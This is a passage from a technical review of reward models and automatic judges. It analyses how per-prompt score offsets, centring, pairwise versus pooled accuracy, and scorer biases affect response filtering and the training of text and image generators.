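|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| 1.7 billion | None | 76.1% | 3.226 |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 73.4% | 3.297 |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| 0.6 billion | None | 74.2% | 3.202 |

At both sizes, the version without a mean target had the highest pairwise accuracy but kept worse responses than the version with correct means. The gap in response quality was 0.118 points at the larger size (confidence interval 0.072 to 0.160) and 0.095 at the smaller, and it had the same sign in all five runs at each size. The accuracy differences are under one percentage point, so they are weak evidence that a mean target harms ranking. But a developer who picked the model with the highest pairwise accuracy would have ended up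 with a worse filter than the version with correct means.

Shuffled means did little or no better than no means at all, so the benefit comes from the information in the correct means rather than from merely having a target for the mean.

A further experiment added a model trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. It used 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2, whose responses also have ratings, for training and the pool of 378 HelpSteer prompts for testing. At 1.7 billion parameters, the Bradley–Terry model ordered 66.8 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 68.1 percent for the model trained on ratings with correct means. When each model picked the best of four responses to a prompt, the mean ratings of their picks differed by 0.016. Both differences are within the margin of error. On the pooled selection, however, the Bradley–Terry model's picks had a mean rating of 3.04 and the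 other model's picks 3.22, a clear difference of 0.18.

The missing mean target explains only part of this. The version trained on ratings without a mean target reached 3.16, although its loss leaves the offsets as free as the Bradley–Terry loss does. About 0.12 of the 0.18 points must have another cause. One possible cause is that the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, so some prompts may end up with much more extreme scores than others. Squared error instead holds each gap to the size of the rating difference.

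Modrzejewski and Radzikowski mention several weaknesses in the training experiments. They tuned the settings for the version with correct means and reused them for the other two, which could have put those two at a disadvantage. They also lost the weights of two of the models trained on pairs. When they trained replacements with the same settings, the versions came out in the same order, but the new models agreed with the originals on only 81 to 85 percent of within-prompt comparisons. This problem does not affect the experiment in the table, whose models they saved.

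### Subtracting the offset

If offsets were arbitrary, removing them should improve a filter, or at least do no harm. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on finished reward models. For each prompt, they had two small language models write twelve reference responses, scored these with the reward model, and subtracted the average of those scores from every candidate's score. This procedure, called reference centring, shifts all of a prompt's candidates by the same amount, so it can change what the filter keeps only by moving whole prompts up or down, not by changing the ranking within a prompt.

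| Reward model | Trained on | Mean rating, original scores | Change after centring | Share of kept responses replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | Pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | Pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu 3 | Pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

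Centring made every selection worse. For Skywork V2, it removed three-quarters of the improvement over random choice. It replaced half of the kept responses, which had a mean rating of 3.31, with responses that had a mean of 2.65, lowering the mean rating of the whole selection by 0.33. Centring also reduced quality at every share of the pool the researchers tried keeping, from 10 to 70 percent.

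This complicates the argument from measurement theory. The Bradley–Terry loss never corrects an offset, yet the offsets of the three models trained on pairs were useful. Removing them did more damage on average than removing the offsets of the three models trained on ratings, though this difference may not hold generally because the groups are small and the models differ in many other ways. An offset can still be informative when the training objective doesn't determine it.

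Removing only part of the offset did not help either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used half the prompts to choose what fraction of the reference average to subtract and tested the choice on the other half. The best fraction was zero in every case but one, where it was a tenth. They also fitted separate weights to the centred score and the reference average. Selections made with these weights differed from those made with the original scores by −0.011 to +0.018 points. On these prompts, the offset already had about the right weight in the original scores.

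The two closed LLM judges in the study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points after centring. WildReward, a reward model trained to produce scores that are comparable across prompts, lost 0.17.

Two further pools used standards other than helpfulness ratings. One had eight summaries of each of 500 news articles, graded by how many of the key facts they contained. Centring lowered the grade of the kept summaries for five of the six models, though one of the five drops was within the margin of error. For the sixth model, ArmoRM, the grade was practically unchanged. The other pool had six responses to each of 541 prompts from IFEval, a set of requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Centring lowered the share of kept responses that met all the conditions by 6 to 11 percentage points for every model. The prompt matters a great deal in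 this pool, since all six responses passed on 218 prompts and none passed on 54. Because the two pools differ from HelpSteer in subject, source of responses and standard, they don't show which of these determines the size of the loss.

### What the offsets contain

The average score for a prompt reflects both the arbitrary constant that pairwise training leaves free and the quality of the responses, since language models answer some questions better than others. Centring, which subtracts a reference average, removes both. The small models that write the references answer hard questions badly, so the averages for those questions are low. Poor candidates answering a hard question therefore lose less than good candidates answering an easy one. This happened in HelpSteer, where the selection had 454 places. After centring, the third of prompts whose candidates had the highest ratings lost between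 29 and 102 places, and the bottom third gained between 28 and 91.

Across HelpSteer prompts, the models' mean scores correlated with the mean human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58, partly because both means cover the same four responses. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the mean score of two of a prompt's responses with the mean rating of the other two, the correlations were 0.22 to 0.31. The human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the models' scores predicted the ratings of other responses nearly as well as human ratings did.

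A reward model could learn this from pairs because it applies the same weights to every prompt (see the discussion of the prompt offset). Missing the point of a question makes an answer worse on any topic, so a model that learns from pairs to penalise this will give all four answers low scores if they all miss the point. In an experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers replaced every prompt with a single fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", so that the models could not judge whether a response fitted its prompt. The correlation between their scores and human ratings across HelpSteer prompts fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

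But responses to the same original prompt still had similar scores, even though the models did not receive that prompt. This part of the offset must come from features the responses share, such as topic or style, and it evidently depended little on their quality.

The clearest evidence of a fault comes from HelpSteer2. To measure how strongly scores cluster by prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the share of score variance that lies between prompts. The share is 100 percent if all responses to a prompt have the same score, and 0 if scores for responses to one prompt are no more alike than scores for responses to different prompts. On HelpSteer2's validation prompts, it was 34 to 64 percent for the six reward models and practically zero for human helpfulness ratings of the same responses.

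When ratings don't differ between prompts, the cost of such clustering is easy to estimate. Let c be the correlation between scores and ratings within prompts, and s the share of score variance between prompts. Across the whole pool, the correlation should then be about

c √(1 − s).

For Skywork V2, c is 0.58 and s is 0.53, so the formula gives 0.40, the same as the observed correlation. For the other five models, the formula is within 0.04 of the observed correlation. The offsets therefore reduce these models' correlation with the ratings by between a fifth and two-fifths.

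A method that removed only the arbitrary part of the offset could recover this loss, but no one has shown how to do that here. For HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report only a cruder method, which centres each prompt's scores on the average for its two rated responses. That average also contains half of the useful information about each response. With this centring, the overall correlation with ratings rose slightly for four models and fell for two, and the mean rating of the kept responses fell for all six.

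HelpSteer2's ratings may also not be the right standard. Its annotators rated a prompt's responses one after another, and people who do this may grade each response relative to its neighbour, as in the experiments on context. The ratings would then miss real differences in quality between responses to different prompts. In the training data, the ratings of two responses to the same prompt were slightly negatively correlated (−0.08), as one would expect from contrast. But 64 percent of the variance in the same annotators' ratings of complexity lay between prompts, so the procedure did not erase every such difference. HelpSteer's annotators rated responses independently, and 26 percent of the variance in their helpfulness ratings lay between prompts. The two datasets also differ in who rated the responses and which systems wrote them, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cannot separate these causes.

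### Thresholds and averages on new prompts

An offset that helps a filter on one set of prompts can still make a fixed threshold unreliable on another. For five of the six models, thresholds that kept 30 percent of responses in half of HelpSteer kept 46 to 60 percent of HelpSteer2 (see the section on measurement theory). The HelpSteer2 responses above the thresholds had mean ratings of 3.19 to 3.39, about the same as in the half of HelpSteer where the researchers had set the thresholds, so most of the extra responses were good. But the share of accepted responses with ratings below 2 rose from 0.4–3.1 percent to 3.4–8.5 percent. The thresholds would therefore have suited a developer who wanted to maintain average quality, but not one who wanted to keep out bad answers. These comparisons are approximate because different people rated the two datasets.

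Even within one dataset, scores can shift with features of the prompt that have little to do with quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-question prompts of HelpSteer2 into a shorter and a longer half. Human ratings of the responses were about the same in both halves, but all seventeen reward models and judges tested gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. If a company's users began to write longer questions, its average reward would fall even if its answers were as good as before.

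The same problem affects comparisons of policies that answered different prompts. In one experiment, five language models each answered one of four subsets of the prompts, and the researchers ranked them by mean reward. They did this for twenty different assignments of the subsets. Four of the twelve reward models always gave the same ranking as when all five language models had answered every prompt. The other eight gave a different ranking for 1 to 12 of the twenty assignments. Reference centring did not reliably bring the rankings closer to those of a large LLM judge.

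### Choosing a filter, and training on what it keeps

One can choose a reward model for filtering by its pairwise accuracy or by the quality of the responses it keeps. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried both methods on nine reward models, choosing with half of the HelpSteer prompts and testing on the other half. Choosing by the quality of the kept responses gave a mean rating 0.04 points higher. This small advantage came entirely from 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. Such prompts don't affect pairwise accuracy, because no response is better than the others, but a filter should still keep all four responses if they are excellent and none if they are poor.

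It is still unknown whether better filtering leads to a better policy. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers filtered a pool of training data by the original scores and by centred scores, then used DPO to train a policy with 1.7 billion parameters on each selection. Only 30 percent of the responses kept by either filter were kept by both. Each trained policy won only 50 to 51 percent of its comparisons with the untrained one, and the LLM judges favoured neither trained policy over the other. The judges were unreliable on such similar answers, giving the same verdict on at most 27 percent of prompts when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. Because neither dataset improved the policy much, the experiment could hardly have detected an advantage for one filter. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski say that it establishes neither a difference nor equivalence.

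### Judges that agree overall but choose badly

The opposite failure occurs when a scorer distinguishes good prompts from bad ones but doesn't reliably identify the best response to a prompt. Landesberg found this in the GPT-5 scores used earlier as an example of a weak ranker, which had a within-prompt correlation of 0.27. Over all the responses, the correlation with the reference labels was 0.47, which a developer might consider acceptable. GPT-5 picked the best of a prompt's four responses 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

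The overall correlation was higher because most of the variation lay between prompts. This was true of 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference labels. An overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt means, ρ_b, and the correlation within prompts, ρ_w. With these shares it is

ρ_b √(0.74 × 0.81) + ρ_w √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.77 ρ_b + 0.22 ρ_w.

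With ρ_w at 0.27, the within-prompt term contributes only 0.06 to the overall correlation. If GPT-5's scores had kept the same prompt means but been unrelated to response quality within each prompt, the overall correlation would still have been 0.41.

All five judges in Landesberg's comparison had a higher correlation overall than within prompts, from GPT-5.2 (0.87 overall, 0.70 within prompts) to Llama 3.3 (0.31 overall, 0.23 within prompts). The gap was smaller on a set of mathematics problems (0.38 overall, 0.30 within prompts), where only 30 percent of the variance in correctness was between prompts. This fits the explanation, since there was less variation between prompts to raise the overall correlation.

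The choice of responses can make a judge look better still. Landesberg's dataset included a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt. Adding these to the test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and GPT-5's share of the possible best-of-n gain from 21 to 67 percent, although GPT-5 was no better at distinguishing between the ordinary responses. A developer choosing among several good drafts should therefore test the judge on drafts of similar quality.

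Rescaling scores with an increasing function can make them better grades, but it can't fix a poor ranking because it leaves the responses in the same order, apart from ties. When Landesberg fitted such a function from judge scores to reference labels, the overall correlation rose by about 23 percent on average, but the quality of the chosen responses hardly changed.

Part of the weakness came from the many ties among GPT-5's scores. Landesberg also asked GPT-5 to compare the two responses directly in 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 60 to 4 percent, and the share of the possible gain rose from 21 to 61 percent. When the separate scores had tied but the reference labels differed, the direct comparison was right 78.5 percent of the time. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences between responses it had scored equally, much as the HelpSteer2 annotators preferred one of two responses they had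 rated the same.

Direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a smaller test, where Landesberg had judges compare every pair among four responses to each prompt. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 14 percentage points less of the possible gain on 100 prompts, and GPT-5 achieved 11 points less on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. Landesberg concludes that the benefit of direct comparison depends on the judge and the task. The reference labels in these experiments are only proxies for quality. All the tests also used a fixed judge to choose among finished responses, so they do not measure what happens when a policy trains on the scores.

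Scores that are unreliable for choosing between outputs within a prompt can still work well for comparing policies, because their errors average out over many prompts. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, calibrated a cheap judge's scores against a small set of more expensive labels and used them to compare five policies on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. With labels for 5 percent of the data, the method ordered 99 percent of policy pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost, and its average accuracy across all the settings they tried was 94 percent. Calibration was essential for estimating each policy's quality, because 95 percent confidence intervals based on the raw scores never contained the true value.

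Pairwise accuracy can also overstate how well a reward model performs at best-of-n selection. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models adapt to what a user asks for. They generated four responses to a task in different styles and wrote a prompt to suit each one. For example, one prompt was a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another was for an explanation suitable for teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models ordered 70 percent of pairs correctly but picked the right response out of four only 49 percent of the time, because the choice is wrong if any of the other three responses scores higher.

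The eleven models in Zhou and Li's main comparison have exactly the same order on pairwise accuracy and best-of-n performance. Pairwise accuracy therefore predicted well which model would choose best, though it was a poor guide to how often a model would be right. Zhou and Li draw a broader conclusion than these results support when they take them as a sign that high pairwise accuracy doesn't necessarily lead to good best-of-n choices.

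### Specialised metrics and general reward models

Researchers in machine translation and summarisation have worked for decades on automatic scoring methods, which they call evaluation metrics. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models serve much the same purpose, and that researchers working on metrics and on reward models largely ignore each other's work. In his analysis of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10 percent of citations went from one field to the other.

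To show the drawback of this, he compared CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, with the two language models that had done best on a reward-model benchmark. The benchmark task was to identify which of two translations human evaluators had rated higher, using only pairs with similar ratings.

| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse, 32 billion parameters | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
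| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |

CometKiwi was the best scorer for translations into Chinese and almost matched the leader for those into German, but it was much worse than GPT-4o for translations into English. A small specialised scorer can therefore compete with far larger general ones on some tasks, and the benchmark's developers should have included one.

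Gehrmann's other experiment tested LLM judges on attribution, which means deciding whether the source article supports everything in a summary. The judges, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with large reasoning budgets, received the same instructions as the human annotators. On 7,793 summaries in several languages, their answers had correlations of 0.42 to 0.50 with the human answers, compared with 0.59 for a dedicated metric.

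The dedicated metric had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same dataset, so it could also learn the annotators' habits. Gehrmann accepts that flaws in the annotations may explain some of the difference, and other studies have found that LLM judges outperform dedicated metrics. He therefore concludes only that it is unclear whether the judges have caught up. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer 89 percent of the time, while human annotators agreed only 73 percent of the time. Gehrmann suggests that the two models rely on similar features of the text. If so, using one to check the other would miss many of their shared errors.

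Translation researchers test separately how well a metric ranks individual translations and how well it ranks whole systems, because success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Gehrmann recommends that developers of reward models adopt this practice and also measure calibration, which RewardBench 2 does not measure. He thinks the two fields should share methods but not merge, because Goodhart's law means that reward models and evaluation metrics cannot replace each other.

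## Tests on images: the same model used to build training data and to evaluate

Researchers who train image generators often use public reward models both to choose training pairs and to measure the result. Shen and colleagues tested nine scorers in both roles and concluded that some are useful for building training data even though they are unreliable evaluators. Their results support part of that conclusion, but many of the differences are too small to interpret.

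### How the scorers work

CLIP is a network trained to match images with their captions, and CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between the vectors it produces for the image and the prompt. Perception Encoder, or Perception for short, is a network with the same kind of training. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" to the question "Does this figure show {text}?"

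Four of the other scorers learned from human preferences. PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices, and HPSv3 is a fine-tuned vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. The fourth is ImageReward (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Annotators rated each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked four to nine images for the same prompt. The rankings for 8,878 prompts produced 136,892 pairs, and ImageReward trained on these with the Bradley–Terry loss, which does not use the ratings.

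The last two scorers are Aesthetic, which uses CLIP's embedding of an image to predict how attractive people will find it, and UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained to assess images.

### Scoring a generator trained on the scorer's own choices

Shen and colleagues used two inpainting generators, BrushNet and the newer FLUX.1 Fill. For each of nine scorers, they built preference pairs from the candidates it rated best and worst out of sixteen, then trained the generators on those pairs with DPO for 2,000 steps. They repeated this with an ensemble of all nine scorers and with randomly chosen pairs as a control. They then evaluated the results with all nine scorers and GPT-4 on two sets of test prompts, BrushBench and EditBench.

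This design allows a simple test of each scorer. If the training pairs favour images with a high CLIPScore, for example, training should raise the average CLIPScore of the generator's images. Six of the nine scorers passed this test in all four combinations of generator and benchmark. The table shows the other three.

| Scorer | Training pairs | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX, BrushBench | FLUX, EditBench |
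|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | None | 26.415 | 27.337 | 26.244 | 27.103 |
| CLIPScore | Random | 26.441 | 27.631 | 26.239 | 27.078 |
| CLIPScore | Its own | 26.461 | 27.710 | 26.233 | 27.072 |
| Perception | None | 26.290 | 26.410 | 25.945 | 26.834 |
| Perception | Random | 26.292 | 26.422 | 25.944 | 26.838 |
| Perception | Its own | 26.310 | 26.515 | 25.951 | 26.818 |
| VQAScore | None | 9.060 | 6.770 | 9.081 | 8.012 |
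| VQAScore | Random | 9.050 | 6.917 | 9.077 | 8.030 |
| VQAScore | Its own | 9.038 | 6.879 | 9.075 | 8.020 |

CLIPScore passed with BrushNet, but with FLUX it fell below the original generator's score on both benchmarks. Perception fell below the original score once. VQAScore fell below it on BrushBench with both generators, and in all four combinations of generator and benchmark it was lower after training on its own pairs than after training on random ones. Shen and colleagues attribute the CLIPScore and Perception failures to coarse pre-training, and the VQAScore failure to the simple question it uses.

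GPT-4's scores, out of 100, give a different picture of the same training data.

| Pairs chosen by | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX, BrushBench | FLUX, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 79.391 | 57.046 | 83.935 | 66.979 |
| Random choice | 79.177 | 56.753 | 83.517 | 66.942 |
| CLIPScore | 79.661 | 57.539 | 83.942 | 66.997 |
| Perception | 80.277 | 57.254 | 84.022 | 68.024 |
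| VQAScore | 78.877 | 56.975 | 83.854 | 66.793 |
| Aesthetic | 81.603 | 58.603 | 83.950 | 67.906 |
| ImageReward | 80.341 | 57.806 | 84.176 | 67.785 |
| PickScore | 82.726 | 59.550 | 84.188 | 67.100 |
| HPSv2 | 79.914 | 57.658 | 84.699 | 68.186 |
| HPSv3 | 80.623 | 57.485 | 84.615 | 68.107 |
| UnifiedReward | 80.333 | 57.185 | 83.950 | 67.372 |
| Ensemble | 82.172 | 58.986 | 84.628 | 67.549 |

Training on the pairs chosen by CLIPScore and Perception improved on the original generator in every column, while training on VQAScore's pairs gave worse results than the original in every column. These results support the conclusion that a scorer can fail as an evaluator and still produce valid preference data.

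### How much the small differences mean

Shen and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs. In CLIPScore's two failures with FLUX, scores of about 26 and 27 fell by 0.011 and 0.031. Random pairs lowered CLIPScore by 0.005 and 0.025 in the same two columns, so its own pairs did only 0.006 worse than random ones in each. With BrushNet on EditBench, random pairs raised CLIPScore by 0.294, which is most of the 0.373 gain from its own pairs. VQAScore passed on EditBench with FLUX by 0.008, but a later table in the paper lists the original generator's score as 8.021 instead of 8.012, which would make the result a failure.

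*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the noise. With scores averaged over 1,632 prompts, the standard deviation across fifteen random seeds was 0.011 to 0.017 for PickScore and 0.06 to 0.08 for HPSv3. With FLUX, training on pairs built with PickScore raised PickScore by 0.014 and 0.012, and training on pairs built with HPSv3 raised HPSv3 by 0.051 and 0.098. Some of the gains that counted as passes are therefore about as large as one standard deviation of seed noise. The comparison is loose because Pham and colleagues generated whole pictures, whereas inpainting leaves much of each picture unchanged.

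GPT-4's scores have the same problem. CLIPScore's pairs raised FLUX's scores by 0.007 and 0.018 points out of 100. Random pairs lowered GPT-4's scores by 0.04 to 0.42 points, and VQAScore's pairs by 0.07 to 0.51. VQAScore's pairs did better than random pairs in two columns and worse in two, so the data show no clear effect. CLIPScore's and Perception's pairs did better than random pairs in all four columns, but each scorer's four columns come from only two training runs, so this agreement is weaker evidence than four separate runs would provide.

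BrushNet trained on CLIPScore's pairs scored higher than the original BrushNet on both benchmarks, according to all nine scorers and GPT-4. This strengthens the case for using CLIPScore to build training data, because its choices evidently reflected some quality that scorers with quite different training also measure.

A later experiment suggests that the three failures came from weak training more than from bad evaluators. Shen and colleagues retrained both generators on the ensemble's pairs, with a learning rate 10 times as high for BrushNet and 100 times as high for FLUX. CLIPScore, Perception and VQAScore rose in all four columns. On EditBench with FLUX, CLIPScore rose from 27.103 to 27.813, Perception from 26.834 to 27.617, VQAScore from 8.021 to 8.434, and GPT-4's score from 66.979 to 72.307. The first three scorers were part of the ensemble, so this is not an independent test, but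 it shows that they can detect a large enough improvement.

Choosing training pairs is also easier than evaluation. The top- and bottom-ranked of sixteen candidates usually differ a great deal, whereas an evaluator has to detect the slight shift in average quality that training produces. Shen and colleagues say that CLIPScore and Perception are less accurate on small benchmarks but still useful for building larger training sets.

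### What the test leaves open

A scorer could match human ratings perfectly and still fail the test if training barely changed the images. A scorer could also pass despite adding large, arbitrary offsets to the scores for each prompt, because the original and trained generators respond to the same prompts and the offsets cancel in the difference between their average scores.

Passing does not prove quality either, since a scorer that measured only brightness would pass easily. HPSv2 passed in all four columns with clear gains. When Shen and colleagues increased the number of candidates and training samples, training on HPSv2's pairs kept raising the scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic, but the scores from GPT-4 fell markedly in the later stages. Shen and colleagues suspect that the reward models share biases.

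That reading depends on GPT-4 being a good judge. To check this, Shen and colleagues had volunteers choose the better image in each of 500 pairs. GPT-4's scores agreed with the volunteers' choices on 86 percent of pairs, HPSv2's on 82 percent, PickScore's and Aesthetic's on 80 percent and ImageReward's on 77 percent. The check left out the three scorers that failed the evaluator test, so it cannot show whether they agree with people less than the others do. It also tests only whether GPT-4 orders pairs correctly, while the main experiment uses its average scores.

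GPT-4's instructions allot 40 points to aesthetic quality, 30 to structural coherence and 30 to agreement with the text, which favours some scorers over others. VQAScore mainly measures agreement with the text, so a generator trained on its choices could get better at following the prompt without its GPT-4 score rising much.

### Brightness, composition and colour

Shen and colleagues also looked at sample images from the trained generators. From these examples, they report that HPSv2 tends to give higher scores to images with bright lighting, crowded detail and vivid colours, and PickScore to images with dim lighting, simple composition and muted colours. They did not measure brightness or colour.

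The scores fit the description, at least for BrushNet. Training BrushNet on PickScore's pairs lowered its HPSv2 score from 27.509 to 27.322 on BrushBench and from 23.076 to 22.933 on EditBench, but the resulting model had the highest GPT-4 scores of any BrushNet version. BrushNet's pictures are already vibrant, and PickScore corrects this because it favors more muted pictures. Training on HPSv2's pairs made BrushNet's pictures too bright and unnaturally vivid. FLUX produces plainer pictures, and among its versions, the one trained on HPSv2's pairs had the highest GPT-4 scores on both benchmarks.

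The value of a scorer's choices therefore depends on the generator, and a single measure of a reward model's quality cannot capture this. A scorer's bias can improve a generator that errs in the opposite direction and harm one that already errs the same way.

The ensemble reduces this dependence by ranking the sixteen candidates with each scorer and averaging the ranks, which works even when the scores have different units. The ensemble came second in three of GPT-4's four columns and sixth in the other. PickScore had a slightly larger average gain (1.55 points against 1.50), but nearly all of PickScore's gain came from BrushNet. The ensemble's smallest gain over the original generator was 0.57 points, larger than the smallest gain of any single scorer. In the experiments with more candidates and samples, the ensemble also avoided the decline seen with HPSv2. A developer who does not know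 which way a generator errs would have good reason to choose the ensemble.

### Scorers compared with human ratings

Human ratings of single images test grading more directly. *T2I-Eval-R1* (Ma, Lan et al., 2025) compared many scorers with such ratings. People rated how faithfully an image follows its prompt on the TIFA benchmark, and several qualities on T2I-Eval. The table gives rank correlations with the ratings.

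| Scorer | Faithfulness, TIFA | Overall quality, T2I-Eval | Appearance, T2I-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| ImageReward | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| PickScore | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| CLIPScore | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

In one study, VQAScore agrees with people on faithfulness almost as well as people agree with each other, and much better than PickScore does. But in a separate experiment by Shen and colleagues, training BrushNet on PickScore's pairs raised its GPT-4 scores by 3.3 and 2.5 points, while training on VQAScore's pairs did not raise them.

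Differences between the two tasks may explain much of this. TIFA and T2I-Eval test whole images generated from text, and a generator can easily omit an object or give it the wrong colour. In inpainting, most of the picture may already be correct. VQAScore is a probability, so the BrushBench averages of about 9 are presumably probabilities of about 0.9 multiplied by ten. If all sixteen candidates show what the prompt describes, their VQAScores will all be near the maximum, and the choice between them will be largely random. GPT-4's emphasis on looks could also contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because VQAScore correlated better than PickScore even with ratings of appearance.

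As with Landesberg's LLM judges, a high correlation over many prompts doesn't guarantee good ranking within each prompt. Ma and colleagues also tested some scorers on ImageReward's preference pairs. CLIPScore ordered 55 percent of the pairs correctly, UnifiedReward 56 percent, ImageReward 65 percent and their own model 66 percent. They did not include VQAScore or PickScore in that test, so we can't tell from their results which of those two ranks better within a prompt.

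### The same images within and across prompts

Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*, tested both abilities on the same images. Their first test used 357,500 images from BAGEL, a model that generates text and images. They used an object detector to check whether each image showed what its prompt specified. They then measured how often a correct image outscored an incorrect one, first when both came from the same prompt and then when they came from the whole pool. Their version of VQAScore asks the model Qwen2.5-VL whether the image matches the prompt.

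A second test used human ratings from 1 to 5 of 9,600 images from six other generators. Chance is 50 percent throughout.

| Scorer | Detector, same prompt | Detector, all prompts | Human ratings, same prompt | Human ratings, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore with Qwen2.5-VL | 75.0% | 76.5% | 74.6% | 85.4% |
| ImageReward | 63.0% | 59.3% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| PickScore | 57.7% | 61.1% | 71.8% | 77.0% |
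| CLIPScore | 58.9% | 53.7% | 61.6% | 63.0% |
| Aesthetic | 50.7% | 49.7% | 63.0% | 62.6% |

The two detector columns use the same labels, so they compare the two abilities fairly. ImageReward and CLIPScore lose about 4 and 5 percentage points when the images can come from different prompts, while PickScore and VQAScore gain a little. PickScore learned only from choices between images for the same prompt, yet its scores remained comparable across prompts, much as the offsets of text reward models did in Poolwise. The human columns are harder to compare because the same-prompt test includes images rated only one point apart, while the pooled test compares images rated at least 4 with images rated at most 2. That larger gap alone would make the pooled test easier.

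VQAScore came first in every column, so its weak results in inpainting don't mean that scorers of this type can't rank images for one prompt. Chen and colleagues then trained BAGEL with these scores. The new version improved by 5 points on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, and its text-rendering score rose ninefold.

Their training method weights every image by

w = exp(5(r − μ)/σ),

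where r is the image's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all prompts. Adding a constant c to every score for one prompt multiplies that prompt's weights by about exp(5c/σ). The ratio between the weights of any two of its images stays the same. A prompt offset of 0.2 standard deviations would therefore make the prompt count 2.7 times as much in training without changing which of its images the generator learns to favour.

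Even this scorer worked poorly as a pass-or-fail test. A threshold of 0.5, the obvious choice because its scores cluster near 0 and 1, missed more than half of the images that the detector marked incorrect. A score can rank images reasonably well across prompts even if its midpoint doesn't separate acceptable images from unacceptable ones.

### One image with two captions

Pairs labeled by people may not show whether a scorer interprets the picture correctly. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept the image fixed and gave the scorer a correct caption and an incorrect one, which might have a wrong count or two objects swapped. The paper also measured ordinary pairwise accuracy on ImageReward's test set.

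| Scorer | Preference pairs | Correct caption scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 68.2% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 63.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 66.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, probability of "yes" | 56.6% | 89.4% |

ImageReward's annotators agreed with one another only 65 percent of the time, so the preference scores are not as low as they look. The scorer in the last row, which is of the VQAScore type, predicts human preferences slightly worse than CLIP but recognises correct captions far better than any of the others. This fits the mixed record of VQAScore, which did well when the standard was faithfulness and had no clear benefit when GPT-4 judged mostly by appearance.

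Su and colleagues attribute HPSv3's lower caption accuracy to its training on preferences, which they think eroded the visual reasoning of the model it started from. Prompt offsets may also contribute. Two captions for the same image are two prompts, and their offsets can differ, so HPSv3 could detect the wrong count and still give the wrong caption a higher score. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

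To address both problems, they added pairs with one image and two captions to ImageReward's data, which made up about a quarter of the total. These pairs constrain the offsets because they connect different prompts, and they cancel any part of the score that depends only on the image, such as its beauty. The new model ordered 66.3 percent of the preference pairs correctly. When it chose the best of fifty images from the generator SD-Turbo, 64.5 percent of its choices passed GenEval, compared with 62.4 percent for the next-best scorer.

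Ranking within a prompt can also fail on unfamiliar prompts. In *TIT-Score*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) had people compare images made from 200 prompts averaging over 250 words. They collected comparisons because they considered ratings of such images unreliable. On 12,832 pairs, CLIPScore, PickScore and a later version of HPSv2 ordered 49 percent correctly and ImageReward 51 percent, no better than guessing. VQAScore ordered 58 percent correctly. Training pairs built with PickScore from prompts like these would have almost random labels.

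### Averages in published results

Most papers on training image generators report average reward scores. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports averages from PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, Aesthetic and ImageReward on three sets of prompts. On one set, its method raised the average ImageReward score of the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from −0.15 to 0.54. The generator was tested on the same prompts before and after training, so the comparison is sound in that respect.

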